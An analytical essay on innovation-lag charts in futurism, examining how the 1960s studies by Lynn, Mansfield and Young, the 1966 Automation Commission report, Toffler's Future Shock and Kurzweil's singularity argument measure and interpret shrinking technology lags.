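# Innovation-lag charts in accelerating-change futurism, from Future Shock to the singularity

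## What do innovation-lag charts measure, and what are they said to prove?

An innovation-lag chart compares how many years successive technologies took to get from one stage to another, such as from the laboratory to first sale, or from first sale to fifty million users. Since the 1960s, writers on the future have used such charts as evidence that technological change is speeding up. They usually argue that old inventions took decades to reach people and recent ones took a few years, so the next ones should arrive even sooner.

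A typical popular table, from the infographics publisher Visual Capitalist, lists the time taken to reach 50 million users: 50 years for the telephone, 22 for television, 12 for the mobile phone, 7 for the internet, and 19 days for the mobile game Pokémon Go. AI is now among the fastest entries in such comparisons. TIME reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million monthly users within two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in under three years, and that this uptake was faster than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone.

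Some futurists go further and argue that if change keeps accelerating, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, cannot be far off. The best-known version of this view comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that accelerating progress would lead to a "singularity", a period when machine intelligence drives change too fast for unaided humans to follow. How much the charts support that prediction depends on what they measure, which varies from chart to chart.

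### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists who study technology usually divide its history into stages. In the National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy*, invention is a discovery and its development into a prototype, innovation is the further development of the prototype into a product for sale, and diffusion is the product's spread among its users. For the transistor, invention ran from the late 1930s, when Bell Telephone Laboratories began basic research on solid-state physics, to the first working model in 1947. Innovation ended and diffusion began in 1954, when Texas Instruments introduced a commercial silicon transistor.

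The innovation lag is the time between an invention or discovery and its first commercial introduction. "Innovation" here means only that introduction, though in everyday speech it can mean anything new. Lag compression is the claim that these lags have shortened over time.

Radio went through the same stages less neatly. The economist Rupert Maclaurin writes in *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* (1949) that the physicist Heinrich Hertz transmitted and detected wireless signals in a laboratory in 1887. Guglielmo Marconi received a message over two miles in 1896. In 1907 Lee de Forest applied for a patent on the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify a weak signal, and in 1915 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company sent speech from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower.

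By then radio had commercial uses, but as a wireless substitute for the telegraph and the telephone. The household product dates from 1920. Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, was broadcasting regularly to amateurs around Pittsburgh, and the response led a local department store to stock crystal receivers and advertise them at ten dollars and up. They sold out in a few weeks. Westinghouse opened its own station, KDKA, that November. Radio then spread quickly. In *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949*, Caldwell (1950) counted 60,000 American homes with a radio in 1922 and five million in 1926. According to U.S. Census Bureau figures, the number reached 27.5 million by 1939.

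Engineers kept inventing after radios went on sale. General Electric brought out a much better loudspeaker in 1925, and Edwin Armstrong announced FM in 1933. Anyone who gives radio a single invention date is choosing one event from a long series.

### Four intervals

The literature on accelerating change draws on four different intervals, often without separating them.

The innovation lag, in the strict sense, is the time from discovery to first sale. It reflects how long scientists, engineers and investors need to turn a finding into something people will pay for. In the 1960s, Frank Lynn estimated this lag for twenty major innovations.

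The period from first sale to peak production begins when the innovation lag ends. Robert B. Young of the Stanford Research Institute used this measure for household appliances. It tracks the growth of an industry, so it depends on factories and demand as well as the technology.

Most popular charts define adoption time as the time from a technology's first sale until a set share of people use it. In a talk published in a journal, Kurzweil (2006) set that share at a quarter of the US population; others use a round number of people, such as 50 million. The chart-maker must also choose a base year from which to start counting, which need not be the year of first sale.

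The time between one major breakthrough and the next is a gap between two separate events, such as the appearance of writing and printing, not a lag within the life of a single technology. A chart of such gaps depends on which events its author counts as major.

These intervals can change independently. Firms might take as long as ever to turn discoveries into products while the finished products spread faster. A phone app, for example, can spread quickly because it needs no new wires or assembly lines. Yet writers on acceleration readily move from discussing one interval to discussing another. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler presented Lynn's interval and Young's as parts of one accelerating cycle of idea, application and diffusion. Kurzweil presented the adoption chart as showing the "paradigm shift rate", his term for the overall pace of technical progress, and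 followed it with a chart of the time from one paradigm shift to the next.

Radio has a value on all four measures:

| Interval | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first sale | Hertz's experiment, 1887 | Receivers in a department store, 1920 | 33 |
| First sale to peak production | 1920 | Best sales year: 1929 as seen from 1934, 1941 as seen from 1941 | 9 or 21 |
| First sale to a quarter of Americans | 1920 | Between 1925 and 1930 | 5 to 10 |
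| One breakthrough to the next | Broadcasting, 1920 | FM, 1933, or US standards for commercial television, 1941 | 13 or 21 |

### How the end points change the number

Even within one row of that table, the answer moves with the dates. The economist John Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, collected innovation lags for 35 products and processes. Enos dated an invention from "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" and an innovation from the first commercial application or sale. On those rules radio became four entries:

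| Entry | Invention | Innovation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless telegraph | 1889 | 1897 | 8 |
| Wireless telephone | 1900 | 1908 | 8 |
| Triode vacuum tube | 1907 | 1914 | 7 |
| Radio (oscillator) | 1912 | 1920 | 8 |

Radio can be described as having one lag of about three decades or four lags of seven or eight years. Both descriptions fit the historical record, and nothing in it makes only one of them correct. A historian of science might well start counting from Hertz, while an investor in Westinghouse might start from the oscillator. Enos also dates Hertz's work two years later than Maclaurin does.

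The petroleum industry, Enos's main subject, has a sharper example. The Burton process for making gasoline from heavy oil went into commercial use in 1913. The lag was 24 years if its invention was the 1889 English patent on distilling oil under pressure, but three years if it was William Burton's own more specific idea of 1910. Enos listed both figures and called the selection of inventions for these refining processes "quite arbitrary".

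The end point, peak production, is also uncertain while a product is still on the market, because a later year may exceed the best so far. Maclaurin's sales table shows 4.4 million home radio sets sold in 1929, 3 million in 1932 and 13 million in 1941. An analyst working in 1934 would have dated the peak to 1929, nine years after 1920, while one working in 1941 would have dated it to that year, twenty-one years after 1920, without knowing whether sales would keep rising.

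Adoption time depends on the year from which it is counted. In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, the Norwegian writer Gisle Hannemyr estimated the number of American radio users by multiplying the number of households with a set by average household size. This gives 17 million users five years after KDKA opened in 1920 and 56 million after ten, so radio passed 50 million in a little under a decade. Hannemyr notes that radio's invention could also be dated to 1894, when Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph. Counted from then, radio took about 35 years to reach 50 million users.

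A fixed threshold of 50 million users is also easier for later technologies to reach because the population has grown. Fifty million people were about two-fifths of the US population in 1930 and less than a fifth in the late 1990s. Counting users worldwide, as Microsoft does for AI, makes the threshold easier still to reach. Who counts as a user can also change from row to row. Hannemyr counts everyone in a home with a radio, TIME counts monthly active users for ChatGPT, and Microsoft counts people who have used an AI tool.

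A gradual shift in how a chart's dates are chosen distorts it much more than a single wrong date, because the shift can create a trend. If a chart-maker dates radio from a laboratory experiment but a chatbot from its public release, the chatbot's interval will be shorter even if the pace of technology has not changed.

### Straight-line and exponential falls

Even if the dates are sound and the lags really have become shorter, the decline could be linear or exponential. A lag that declines linearly loses the same number of years in each period, while one that declines exponentially loses the same fraction of its length. The halving time is how long an exponentially declining lag takes to fall by half.

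Take an invented case in which the average innovation lag was 40 years in 1900 and 10 years in 1950. Both shapes fit those two figures exactly:

| Year | Straight-line fall | Exponential fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 40 | 40 |
| 1925 | 25 | 20 |
| 1950 | 10 | 10 |
| 1975 | (zero around 1967) | 5 |
| 2000 | – | 2.5 |

The straight line loses 0.6 years of lag per calendar year. The exponential curve has a halving time of 25 years. In general, if the lag starts at L₀ and has a halving time of H years, then after t years it is

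L(t) = L₀ × 2^(−t/H).

Rearranging gives the halving time implied by any two lags: H = t × ln 2 / ln(L₀/L). Here H is 50 × ln 2 / ln 4, or 25 years.

Two averages are therefore enough to calculate a halving time, but they give no evidence that the fall was exponential. That requires at least a third observation, which must be fairly precise because the two curves in the example differ by only five years in 1925, while real lags vary widely. The lags in Enos's 35 cases range from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 for the fluorescent lamp, with a mean of 13.6 years and a standard deviation of 16.3.

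Innovation-lag charts often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. An exponential fall appears as a straight line, while a fall by a constant number of years appears as a downward curve that gets steeper as it nears zero. A steepening curve is therefore not enough to establish that the halving time itself is shrinking.

Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that "paradigm shift times are halving every decade". If the interval between breakthroughs halves, twice as many fit into the same number of years, which is why he also describes the rate of progress as doubling every decade. At that pace, a ten-year interval would shrink to less than four days within a century. This understates Kurzweil's claim, because he thought the acceleration was itself accelerating.

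### The argument from lags to AGI

The full argument has five steps. Toffler supplies the first two and uses them to conclude, in *Future Shock*, that people are in danger of being overwhelmed by the pace of change. Kurzweil continues the argument through to machine intelligence, and also uses evidence other than the lag charts, chiefly the growth in computing speed per dollar.

1. Lags have fallen. This is a historical claim, and its truth depends on consistent dates and a fair choice of technologies. It also has to specify which of the four intervals has become shorter.

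2. Falling lags show faster technical progress. Toffler's reason is that technology feeds on itself: once a new machine has spread, it helps people to think of further machines, so a shorter wait at any stage speeds up the whole cycle. The step moves from how quickly products reach buyers to how quickly technology as a whole advances.

3. The speed-up is exponential. Kurzweil derives this from the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that evolutionary processes, technology among them, speed up exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. As a reading of the charts, it needs enough good observations to tell an exponential fall from other kinds.

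4. The speed-up will continue. Kurzweil accepts that any particular method runs out, and expected the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019. The essay's answer is that a new method takes over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

5. Therefore AGI is near. In the abstract of the essay, Kurzweil (2001) expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence "within a few decades". To get there from the first four steps, one needs a link between the general pace of technology and the arrival date of one particular invention, including some estimate of how much progress that invention still requires.

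## What did the studies of the 1960s find?

Much of the early evidence for lag compression comes from an inquiry into unemployment. Joblessness in the United States had stayed high since the mid-1950s and many people blamed automation, so in 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to assess the pace of technological change and its effects on work. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), began with a chapter on whether technological change was speeding up.

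The chapter drew on studies by outside experts, two of which concern lags. Frank Lynn measured the time from discovery to sale, and the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how quickly firms copied one another's new techniques. Toffler later presented Lynn's figures alongside Robert B. Young's appliance figures, which come from separate work.

### Lynn's twenty innovations

Lynn (1966), in *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, studied 20 major innovations, from fields that included electronics, plastics, light metals, food, pharmaceuticals and transport. The study fills 65 pages of *Employment impact of technology change* (1966), the second volume of the Commission's appendix. In its main report, the Commission condensed the results into one table of averages, in years:

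| Group | Incubation period | Commercial development period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer products | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial products | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Private funding | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federal funding | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The incubation period runs from the basic discovery and the establishment of technical feasibility to the start of commercial development. Commercial development starts when someone recognizes the commercial potential and commits money to a fairly definite goal, and it ends when the product or process reaches the market. The two periods together are therefore an innovation lag in the strict sense.

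Between the first period and the last, the average total fell by 23 years, or 62 percent, and shorter incubation accounts for 21 of those years. Commercial development averaged seven years, then eight, then five, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's summary that every step had accelerated. In Lynn's sample, discoveries mainly spent less time waiting for someone to pay to turn them into products.

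Incubation is also harder to date than the rest of the lag. A commitment of funds usually leaves a record in a company's or an agency's files, but analysts identify a "basic discovery" in hindsight, and historians have had longer to trace the roots of older technologies. If analysts tend to trace older products further back, the incubation periods they report for those products will be too long.

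Lynn also looked at diffusion. According to the Commission, it sped up considerably between the early part of the century and the interwar years, but only slightly after 1945. Most of the gain in diffusion speed had therefore come by the Second World War, which does not fit well with a process that keeps accelerating.

### After the launch: Mansfield and Young

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) tested a simple model of how quickly a new technique spreads from one firm to another against data on twelve innovations in four industries. The innovations included the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine, the continuous wide-strip mill for rolling steel and the tin container for beer. In the model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt a technique as more of its rivals do, so the share of firms using it follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption is faster for more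 profitable techniques and slower for those that require a larger investment.

According to the Commission, the average time from invention to first use in this sample was about 14 years. It then took one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to follow. Mansfield found only a "slight and unclear tendency" for innovations to spread faster than in the past. A modest trend would be hard to detect in twelve cases that varied so widely. Under the model, a run of unusually profitable techniques would spread quickly in any decade, which could explain any trend that did appear.

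The Commission thought Mansfield's estimates of the time involved were "not very different from Lynn's", but that is true only of Lynn's last period. The average for all 20 of Lynn's innovations must be at least 20 years, because the consumer and industrial groups each averaged 20 years or more. Mansfield's figure of 14 years covers innovations from the 1890s onward. One likely reason for the difference is that Mansfield counted from an invention, while Lynn counted from a basic discovery, which tends to come earlier.

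Young studied consumer appliances and found a much larger change than Mansfield had. As Toffler reported it in *Future Shock*, electrical appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to go from first sale to peak production. Appliances introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan, took eight years.

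The two groups entered very different markets. Most American homes had no electricity in 1920, so the makers of early appliances had to wait for homes to be wired. A 34-year span beginning in 1915 also runs to 1949, through the Depression and a war in which factories largely stopped making household goods. The makers of the later group sold to homes that were already wired, during a long postwar boom. Their sales did grow faster, but under those conditions that is weak evidence that engineers were getting quicker at producing new things.

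Time to peak production is also a flawed measure of speed because output can peak early either when everyone has bought the product or when people have lost interest in it, so a fad and a successful product may both peak in eight years.

### What the Commission concluded

The Commission accepted that the lag between discovery and commercial use had shortened, and said the studies confirmed "the common belief that things happen faster nowadays". It was much more cautious about the implications, concluding that the pace of technological change had increased in recent decades and might increase further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred" and was unlikely in the next ten years. It added that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive". It printed the experts' studies as useful information but explicitly declined to endorse their findings.

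The members also had a more basic reservation, writing that they had no way of knowing whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more revolutionary than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology had been. Counting the years from discovery to sale cannot show which were, because it treats a synthetic fiber and a power station as one case each.

The Commission preferred to measure the overall pace of progress by output per man-hour, the volume of goods and services that an hour of work yields. It grew by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside agriculture, the growth rate rose less, from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The members knew that this measure also reflects education, health and the amount of machinery per worker, and that the earlier period included the Depression. They still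 thought that a true technological revolution would have had a larger effect on output per man-hour.

They described Lynn's shrinking lags as "quite consistent" with the productivity figures, but the match is loose. If the pace of progress varies inversely with the lag, so that halving the lag doubles the pace, then the fall from 24 years between the wars to 14 afterwards means progress became about 70 percent faster. Productivity growth rose by 60 percent with farms included and by 25 percent without them. Neither figure refutes Lynn, since nobody had shown that the relation should be inverse. But inferring faster progress from shorter lags requires some such relation, and the Commission's report does not give one.

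The Commission based a forecast of its own on the length of the lags. It reasoned that if a major discovery could take 14 years to reach even a small commercial application, and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy, then most of the technologies that would matter by the mid-1970s must already be in commercial development, where an observer in 1966 could examine them. Later writers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same table.

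Several members added comments, disagreeing more about urgency than evidence. Reuther and four others thought the report was too calm about the people whom new machines would displace. Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty thought it gave technology too little credit, and saw automation as continuing a 200-year history.

### Did the mix of cases change?

Consumer products in Lynn's sample took 20 years on average, and industrial products took 34. If the early period contained mostly industrial innovations and the late period mostly consumer ones, the overall average would have fallen even if neither kind had become any faster. For example, if four-fifths of the early cases were industrial and four-fifths of the late ones were consumer products, the early average would be 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 20, or 31.2 years, and the late average would be 0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 20, or 22.8 years. That drop of more than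 eight years is over a third of the fall that Lynn found.

A shift from industrial to consumer products cannot fully explain why Lynn's average fell from 37 years to 14. Even a complete switch would lower the average only from 34 years to 20, and both of Lynn's figures lie outside that range.

A shift toward federal funding may also have contributed. Federally funded innovations took 19 years on average, against 31 for privately funded ones, and the US government paid for far more research after 1940 than before. A complete switch from private to federal funding would lower the average by 12 years. The 12 cannot simply be added to the 14, because both comparisons use the same 20 innovations.

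The mix may also explain less than these sums suggest. If Lynn's consumer products came mostly from the later decades, their average of 20 years would reflect the period as well as the kind of product. Separating the two would require an average for each kind of product within each period. Three periods, two markets and two sources of funds make twelve combinations, so the 20 cases average fewer than two per combination, and the Commission's table omits the number of cases in each row.

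Selecting only "major" innovations may also have biased the sample. An innovation from around 1900 had more than half a century to prove its importance before Lynn made a selection, while one from 1950 had about fifteen years. Recent products that caught on slowly would not yet have looked major, so the late group probably overrepresented quick successes. This could have shortened that group's incubation periods if the discoveries that investors pick up early also sell early.

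Averages of so few cases are fragile in any event. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, reported a later set of nine innovations, which the research organization Battelle had followed from first conception to first realization. They averaged 18 years, and Battelle found no evidence that the interval was getting shorter. The three innovations that reached completion in 1960 or later averaged 19 years:

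| Innovation | Conception | Realization | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |

Without the pacemaker, the average for this group would be 12.5 years, and Battelle's sample would seem to show lags shrinking. Klein directed licensing at the chemical company Monsanto and was arguing for long patent terms, an argument that long lags supported. Nine innovations are too few to overturn Lynn's finding, but they show that a sample of similar size, from much the same era, could give the opposite result.

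### Truncation

Lags can also appear to shrink because of truncation, the loss of long intervals when a study ends too soon. If a researcher groups technologies by year of discovery, the recent groups will contain only those that reached the market quickly, because the slow ones have not reached it yet.

Klein's article contains a clear example in a table of seven Monsanto projects. The three that began in the 1940s took 16 years on average to reach commercial success, and the three that began in the 1960s took under nine. But one of the projects from 1943 took 22 years. A project from 1963 that took as long would have succeeded in 1985, eight years after the article appeared, so the table could not have included it. The drop in the average may be due only to the date of publication.

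Whether Lynn's table has the same fault depends on which date Lynn used to assign innovations to periods. Grouping them by discovery would have ruined the comparison, because a discovery made in 1955 could show a lag of ten years at most by the time Lynn finished. Lynn probably used a better rule and grouped them by the start of commercial development. A footnote in the Commission's report describes the sample as 20 innovations "whose commercial development started in the period 1885-1950", and 1885 is also the first year of the earliest group.

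Under that rule, the incubation period could be any length. An innovation first funded for development in 1948 might go back to a discovery in 1940 or 1870, and the full period would count either way. Truncation therefore cannot explain the fall in incubation time, which accounts for almost all of the fall in the total. It could have shortened the measured commercial development period, because products still in development in the mid-1960s would be missing. But that stage averaged five to eight years, and even a case from 1950 had about fifteen years to complete it, so few products are likely to have been left out.

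Grouping by a late date causes a subtler problem when the number of discoveries changes. If half of all discoveries always take ten years to reach development and the other half always take 30, a steady flow of discoveries gives an average incubation period of 20 years. If the number of discoveries per year then doubles, the average falls ten years later, because the quick cases now come from after the doubling while the slow ones still come from before it. There are two quick cases for each slow one, so the average is (10 + 10 + 30) / 3, or 16.7 years. It returns to 20 after another 20 years, when the slow discoveries made after the doubling begin to reach development.

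No individual discovery moved any faster in this example. The Commission listed higher spending on research and development among the reasons for recent progress, so some effect of this kind is plausible in Lynn's last group, though its size is unknown.

Young's figures are much more vulnerable to truncation. By 1970, when Toffler published them, the oldest appliances in the later group had been on sale for 31 years and the newest for 11, so none could have matched the earlier group's average of 34 years. Products whose sales had not yet peaked would also get too short a span, as radio would have in 1934.

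Personal-computer sales later showed how this can go wrong. *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), from the operations-research society INFORMS, summarizes a study which found that sales of 8-bit machines peaked after 11 years and sales of their 16-bit successors after 14. Sales of 32-bit machines had not peaked by 1992. Anyone who had entered 1992 as their peak would have understated the figure for the newest type, and might have reported an acceleration where the two complete cases show a slight slowdown. Part of the drop Young found may well be genuine, though, because most of the later appliances had time to reach figures well above the average of eight years.

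### Two curves through three averages

Even if Lynn's averages are sound, we still need to determine what kind of fall took place. A simple way to plot them is to put each total at the middle of its period, which gives 37 years in 1902, 24 in 1932 and 14 in 1954.5. The average fell by 0.43 years per calendar year between the first two points and by 0.44 between the second and third. The points lie very nearly on a straight line, which reaches zero in about 1986 if extended.

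An exponential curve can also pass through the first and last points. Its halving time is

H = 52.5 × ln 2 / ln(37/14) ≈ 37 years.

The two curves compare as follows:

| Year | Lynn's average | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 1932 | 24 | 23.9 | 21.2 |
| 1954.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1975 | – | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 1986 | – | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 2000 | – | (below zero) | 6.0 |

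The straight line matches the interwar average almost exactly, while the exponential misses it by nearly three years. The innovation lags that Enos collected had a standard deviation of 16.3 years. If Lynn's cases varied as widely, and each period held about seven of them, then each average has a standard error of 16.3/√7, or roughly six years. The standard error is the typical distance between a small sample's average and the average a very large sample would give. A gap of three years is well within this error, so Lynn's three averages are too imprecise to show which shape fits better.

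The straight line also has to fail eventually, however well it fits, because a product cannot go on sale before its discovery. The fall had to slow down at some point before 1986, when the line reaches zero. The exponential avoids this problem, but it falls slowly. If the lag had halved every ten years, the rate Kurzweil later proposed for the time between breakthroughs, it would have gone from 37 years in 1902 to about one year by 1954.5, but Lynn found a lag of 14 years.

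Whether the decline looks like a straight line also depends on which column one plots. Incubation alone averaged 30 years, then 16, then 9. A straight line through the first and last figures gives 18 years for 1932, while an exponential through them, with a halving time of about 30 years, gives 15, which is closer to Lynn's 16. The totals look straighter only because commercial development happened to lengthen by a year between the first and second periods.

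The dates on the horizontal axis are also uncertain. If commercial development in the last group began between 1945 and 1950, as the Commission's footnote implies, the group's midpoint is 1947.5, not 1954.5. The average would then have fallen by 0.43 years per calendar year up to 1932 and by 0.65 after it. A straight line through the end points would reach zero in about 1975, eleven years sooner, and the exponential's halving time would shrink from 37 years to 32. Neither curve would closely fit the interwar average of 24 years, since the line would give 21.8 years and the exponential 19.5.

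## What did Toffler and his contemporaries take from these studies, and what did they leave out?

Lynn's averages reached a mass readership through *Future Shock*, which was published in July 1970 and went through fifteen printings in ten months. Toffler had coined the title phrase in 1965, by analogy with culture shock, for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes too quickly. He used technology to explain why change was speeding up, in a few pages of the second chapter under the heading "The Technological Engine".

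### A cycle with one unmeasured link

Toffler presents the lag figures alongside many other statistics. The number of cities with at least a million people rose from four in 1850 to 141 in 1960. The top speed of transport rose from eight miles per hour by camel caravan in 6000 BC to 100 by steam locomotive in the 1880s, 400 by aircraft in 1938 and 18,000 by space capsule in the 1960s. These series measure size and performance, but Toffler reads them all as one pattern, in which thousands of years of slow change give way to "a sudden bursting of the limits".

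Some of these statistics would look the same under a constant growth rate. Toffler repeats the common remark that 90 percent of the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the number of people entering science doubles every fifteen years and each of them lives another fifty, the share still alive is 1 − 2^(−50/15), or 90 percent, and it stays there as long as the doubling continues. The figure is therefore evidence that science is growing fast, but not that its growth rate is rising.

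Toffler attributes the pattern to a self-feeding cycle of idea, application and diffusion, in which technologies that have spread help people think of new ones. He writes that each step now follows the last faster than it used to.

The three-stage loop has three intervals. Lynn's study covers the time from idea to application, and Young's covers the time from application to diffusion. Toffler gives examples but no figures for the third interval, from diffusion to a new idea, which closes the loop. His examples are that the clock came before the Newtonian picture of the universe as a great mechanism, and that the computer made a sophisticated space program possible.

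The missing figure could change the result considerably. If we add Lynn's and Young's averages as though they described the same products, the measured part of the loop took 37 + 34 = 71 years early in the century and 14 + 8 = 22 years after the war, so it became more than three times as fast. If the unmeasured part took 30 years in both periods (an invented figure, as any other would be), the whole loop would have gone from 101 years to 52, becoming only about twice as fast.

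Toffler also argues that engineers can combine each new machine with the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially while the number of machines grows arithmetically. That is correct if a combination can have any number of parts. There are 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more among n machines, which is 1,013 for ten machines and over a million for twenty. If only pairs count, the numbers are 45 and 190. Most of these combinations are useless, and someone still has to find the useful ones, such as the washer-dryer. The argument gives a reason to expect more inventions each year, but it does not explain why the time each one takes to reach the shops, which Lynn measured, should get shorter.

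### Conic sections, ether and canned food

Before giving any averages, Toffler describes how long people used to wait for an idea to become useful:

| Idea | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Apollonius of Perga's conic sections | Use in engineering problems | 2,000 years |
| Paracelsus's discovery that ether could serve as an anaesthetic | Use as an anaesthetic | Centuries |
| English typewriter patent, 1714 | Typewriters on sale | 150 years |
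| Machine that mowed, threshed and bagged grain, 1836 | Combines on sale, 1930s | 100 years |
| Nicolas Appert's method of canning | Canning important in the food industry | 100 years |

He then writes that such delays are now "almost unthinkable".

These delays start and end at different kinds of event. Those for the typewriter and the combine end at a first sale, so they are innovation lags in the strict sense. The delay for canning ends when canning became important to an industry, which is partway through diffusion. The delay for conic sections starts with pure geometry that an engineer in ancient Greece had no obvious way to turn into a product.

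The examples are also all slow ones. Someone who chose quick cases could tell a different story about the past, since Enos gave the wireless telegraph a lag of only eight years. Truncation also affects the comparison, because Toffler's book could not have included a discovery from 1950 that nobody would use until 2050.

Toffler's notes cite a 1965 paper that Richard Lesher and George Howick wrote for the Commission as the source for the material on delays. The canning example comes from an article on preserving food by radiation. By the time the Senate Select Committee on Small Business held its *Technology Transfer* (1967) hearings, Lesher ran technology utilization at NASA, the US space agency, and Howick directed the division that did the work. People whose job is to find uses for existing technology have good reason to collect stories of ideas that lay unused. Because the paper was written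 for the Commission, most of the anecdotes also come from the same government inquiry as the main statistic, so they are less independent than they look.

### "More than sixty percent"

After the anecdotes come the two studies. Toffler writes that, according to Lynn, "more than sixty percent has been slashed" since the start of the century from the average time needed to turn a major discovery into something useful. This compares the first and last of Lynn's totals:

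(37 − 14) / 37 = 62 percent.

For household appliances, Toffler reports that the lag had shrunk by "more than 76 percent", which follows from Young's averages:

(34 − 8) / 34 = 76.5 percent.

Both calculations are right, but Toffler gives Young's averages in years and Lynn's result only as a percentage. Having just told readers that long delays are almost unthinkable, he reports a cut of more than sixty percent without saying that a lag of 14 years remained. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had the same figures and described the lag as "still substantial".

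The single percentage also doesn't show that nearly all of the fall came in the incubation period. Toffler goes on to write that a "vast and growing research and development industry" is working to cut the lag further, yet the time that products spent in funded development had barely changed. Industrial laboratories may still have helped shorten incubation, since a company with scientists on its staff can notice a promising discovery sooner, but we can't tell from the averages whether they did.

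### What was on the pages that Toffler cited

Toffler's notes refer readers to pages 3 and 4 of the Commission's report. Those pages contain Lynn's table, along with three points that *Future Shock* omits: the slight postwar gain in diffusion speed, Mansfield's weak trend, and the warning about small numbers of case studies. *Future Shock* also doesn't mention that the Commission called Lynn's sample "limited", or that consumer innovations went through development and diffusion nearly twice as fast as industrial ones. Two pages earlier, the Commission had written that the evidence was too weak to support "sweeping pronouncements" about how fast science and technology were advancing.

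These omissions weaken Toffler's claim about diffusion most. He writes that its pace "is rising with astonishing speed", and his evidence is Young's study of appliances. Lynn and Mansfield had also studied diffusion, and neither found such a rise in the postwar years. Young also sampled only household goods, the kind of product that spread fastest in Lynn's study. Together, the three studies suggest that some household products were catching on much faster than before, but that nobody had shown the same for technology in general.

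Toffler's claim about the time from idea to application is better supported, since the Commission agreed that this time had shortened. He could easily have mentioned the sample size, though a popular book need not reproduce every footnote.

### Which version of Lynn?

Toffler names four of Lynn's twenty innovations: frozen food, antibiotics, integrated circuits and synthetic leather. The Commission's summary of the study does not name any, so he must have found them elsewhere. In his notes, he first cites Lynn's article "Our Accelerating Technological Change", from the March 1967 issue of *Management Review*, and gives the Commission's report as a further reference. The examples therefore probably come from that four-page article for managers, not from the 65-page study.

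Integrated circuits do not fit the Commission's description of the sample. The Commission states in a footnote that the commercial development of all 20 innovations had started by 1950, but engineers built the first integrated circuits only in the late 1950s. Either the footnote is wrong or the circuits were not in the original sample. An error in the footnote is more likely, because the last period in the Commission's table runs to 1964.

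If the footnote is wrong, the best midpoint for Lynn's last group is 1954.5 after all, and the three averages lie close to a straight line. But truncation is then a more serious worry. An innovation whose development began around 1960 could appear in a study published in 1966 only if it reached the market within about six years. Any slower projects from the same years would be missing, which would lower the last group's average commercial development period. That average was five years, compared with eight for the group before it, and truncation could explain some of the difference.

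### What Toffler wanted the figures for

*Future Shock* is about whether people can cope with rapid change. The sociologist William Ogburn had traced social strain to "cultural lag", in which some parts of society change faster than others. Toffler was concerned instead with the gap between how fast people's surroundings change and how fast people can adjust. He argued that the speed of change has effects of its own, whatever the direction. The chapter presents computers as a source of new ideas and machines, and its argument doesn't depend on their becoming intelligent.

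The innovation lag is an odd statistic to choose for this purpose, because people don't feel how long a discovery sat in a journal before a company noticed it. They notice how many new things arrive each year, and a falling lag affects that number less than one might expect.

Suppose that scientists make discoveries at a steady rate and that the lag falls by 0.44 years per calendar year, roughly as Lynn's average did. Over ten years the lag falls by 4.4 years, so the products that arrive in that time come from 14.4 years' worth of discoveries. New products therefore arrive 44 percent faster than they would if the lag stayed the same. The rate stays at that level while the lag keeps falling, then drops back to where it started once the lag stops falling. The flow of new products can keep growing only if the rate of discovery keeps growing too, and Lynn's study did not measure that rate.

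Toffler calls knowledge the fuel of the technological engine and offers some evidence that it is growing faster. Before 1500, European publishers produced perhaps 1,000 titles a year. By 1950 they produced 120,000 a year, and by 1960 they produced 100,000 every seven and a half months, a rate of 160,000 a year. Toffler concedes that not every book adds to knowledge, and offers the chemical elements as a rough check. Some 200 years separated the discoveries of the 11th and 12th elements, while chemists since 1900 had isolated a new one about every three years. But nature supplies a limited number of elements, as Toffler's own phrase "the remaining elements" implies, so their discovery can speed up for centuries but must eventually slow.

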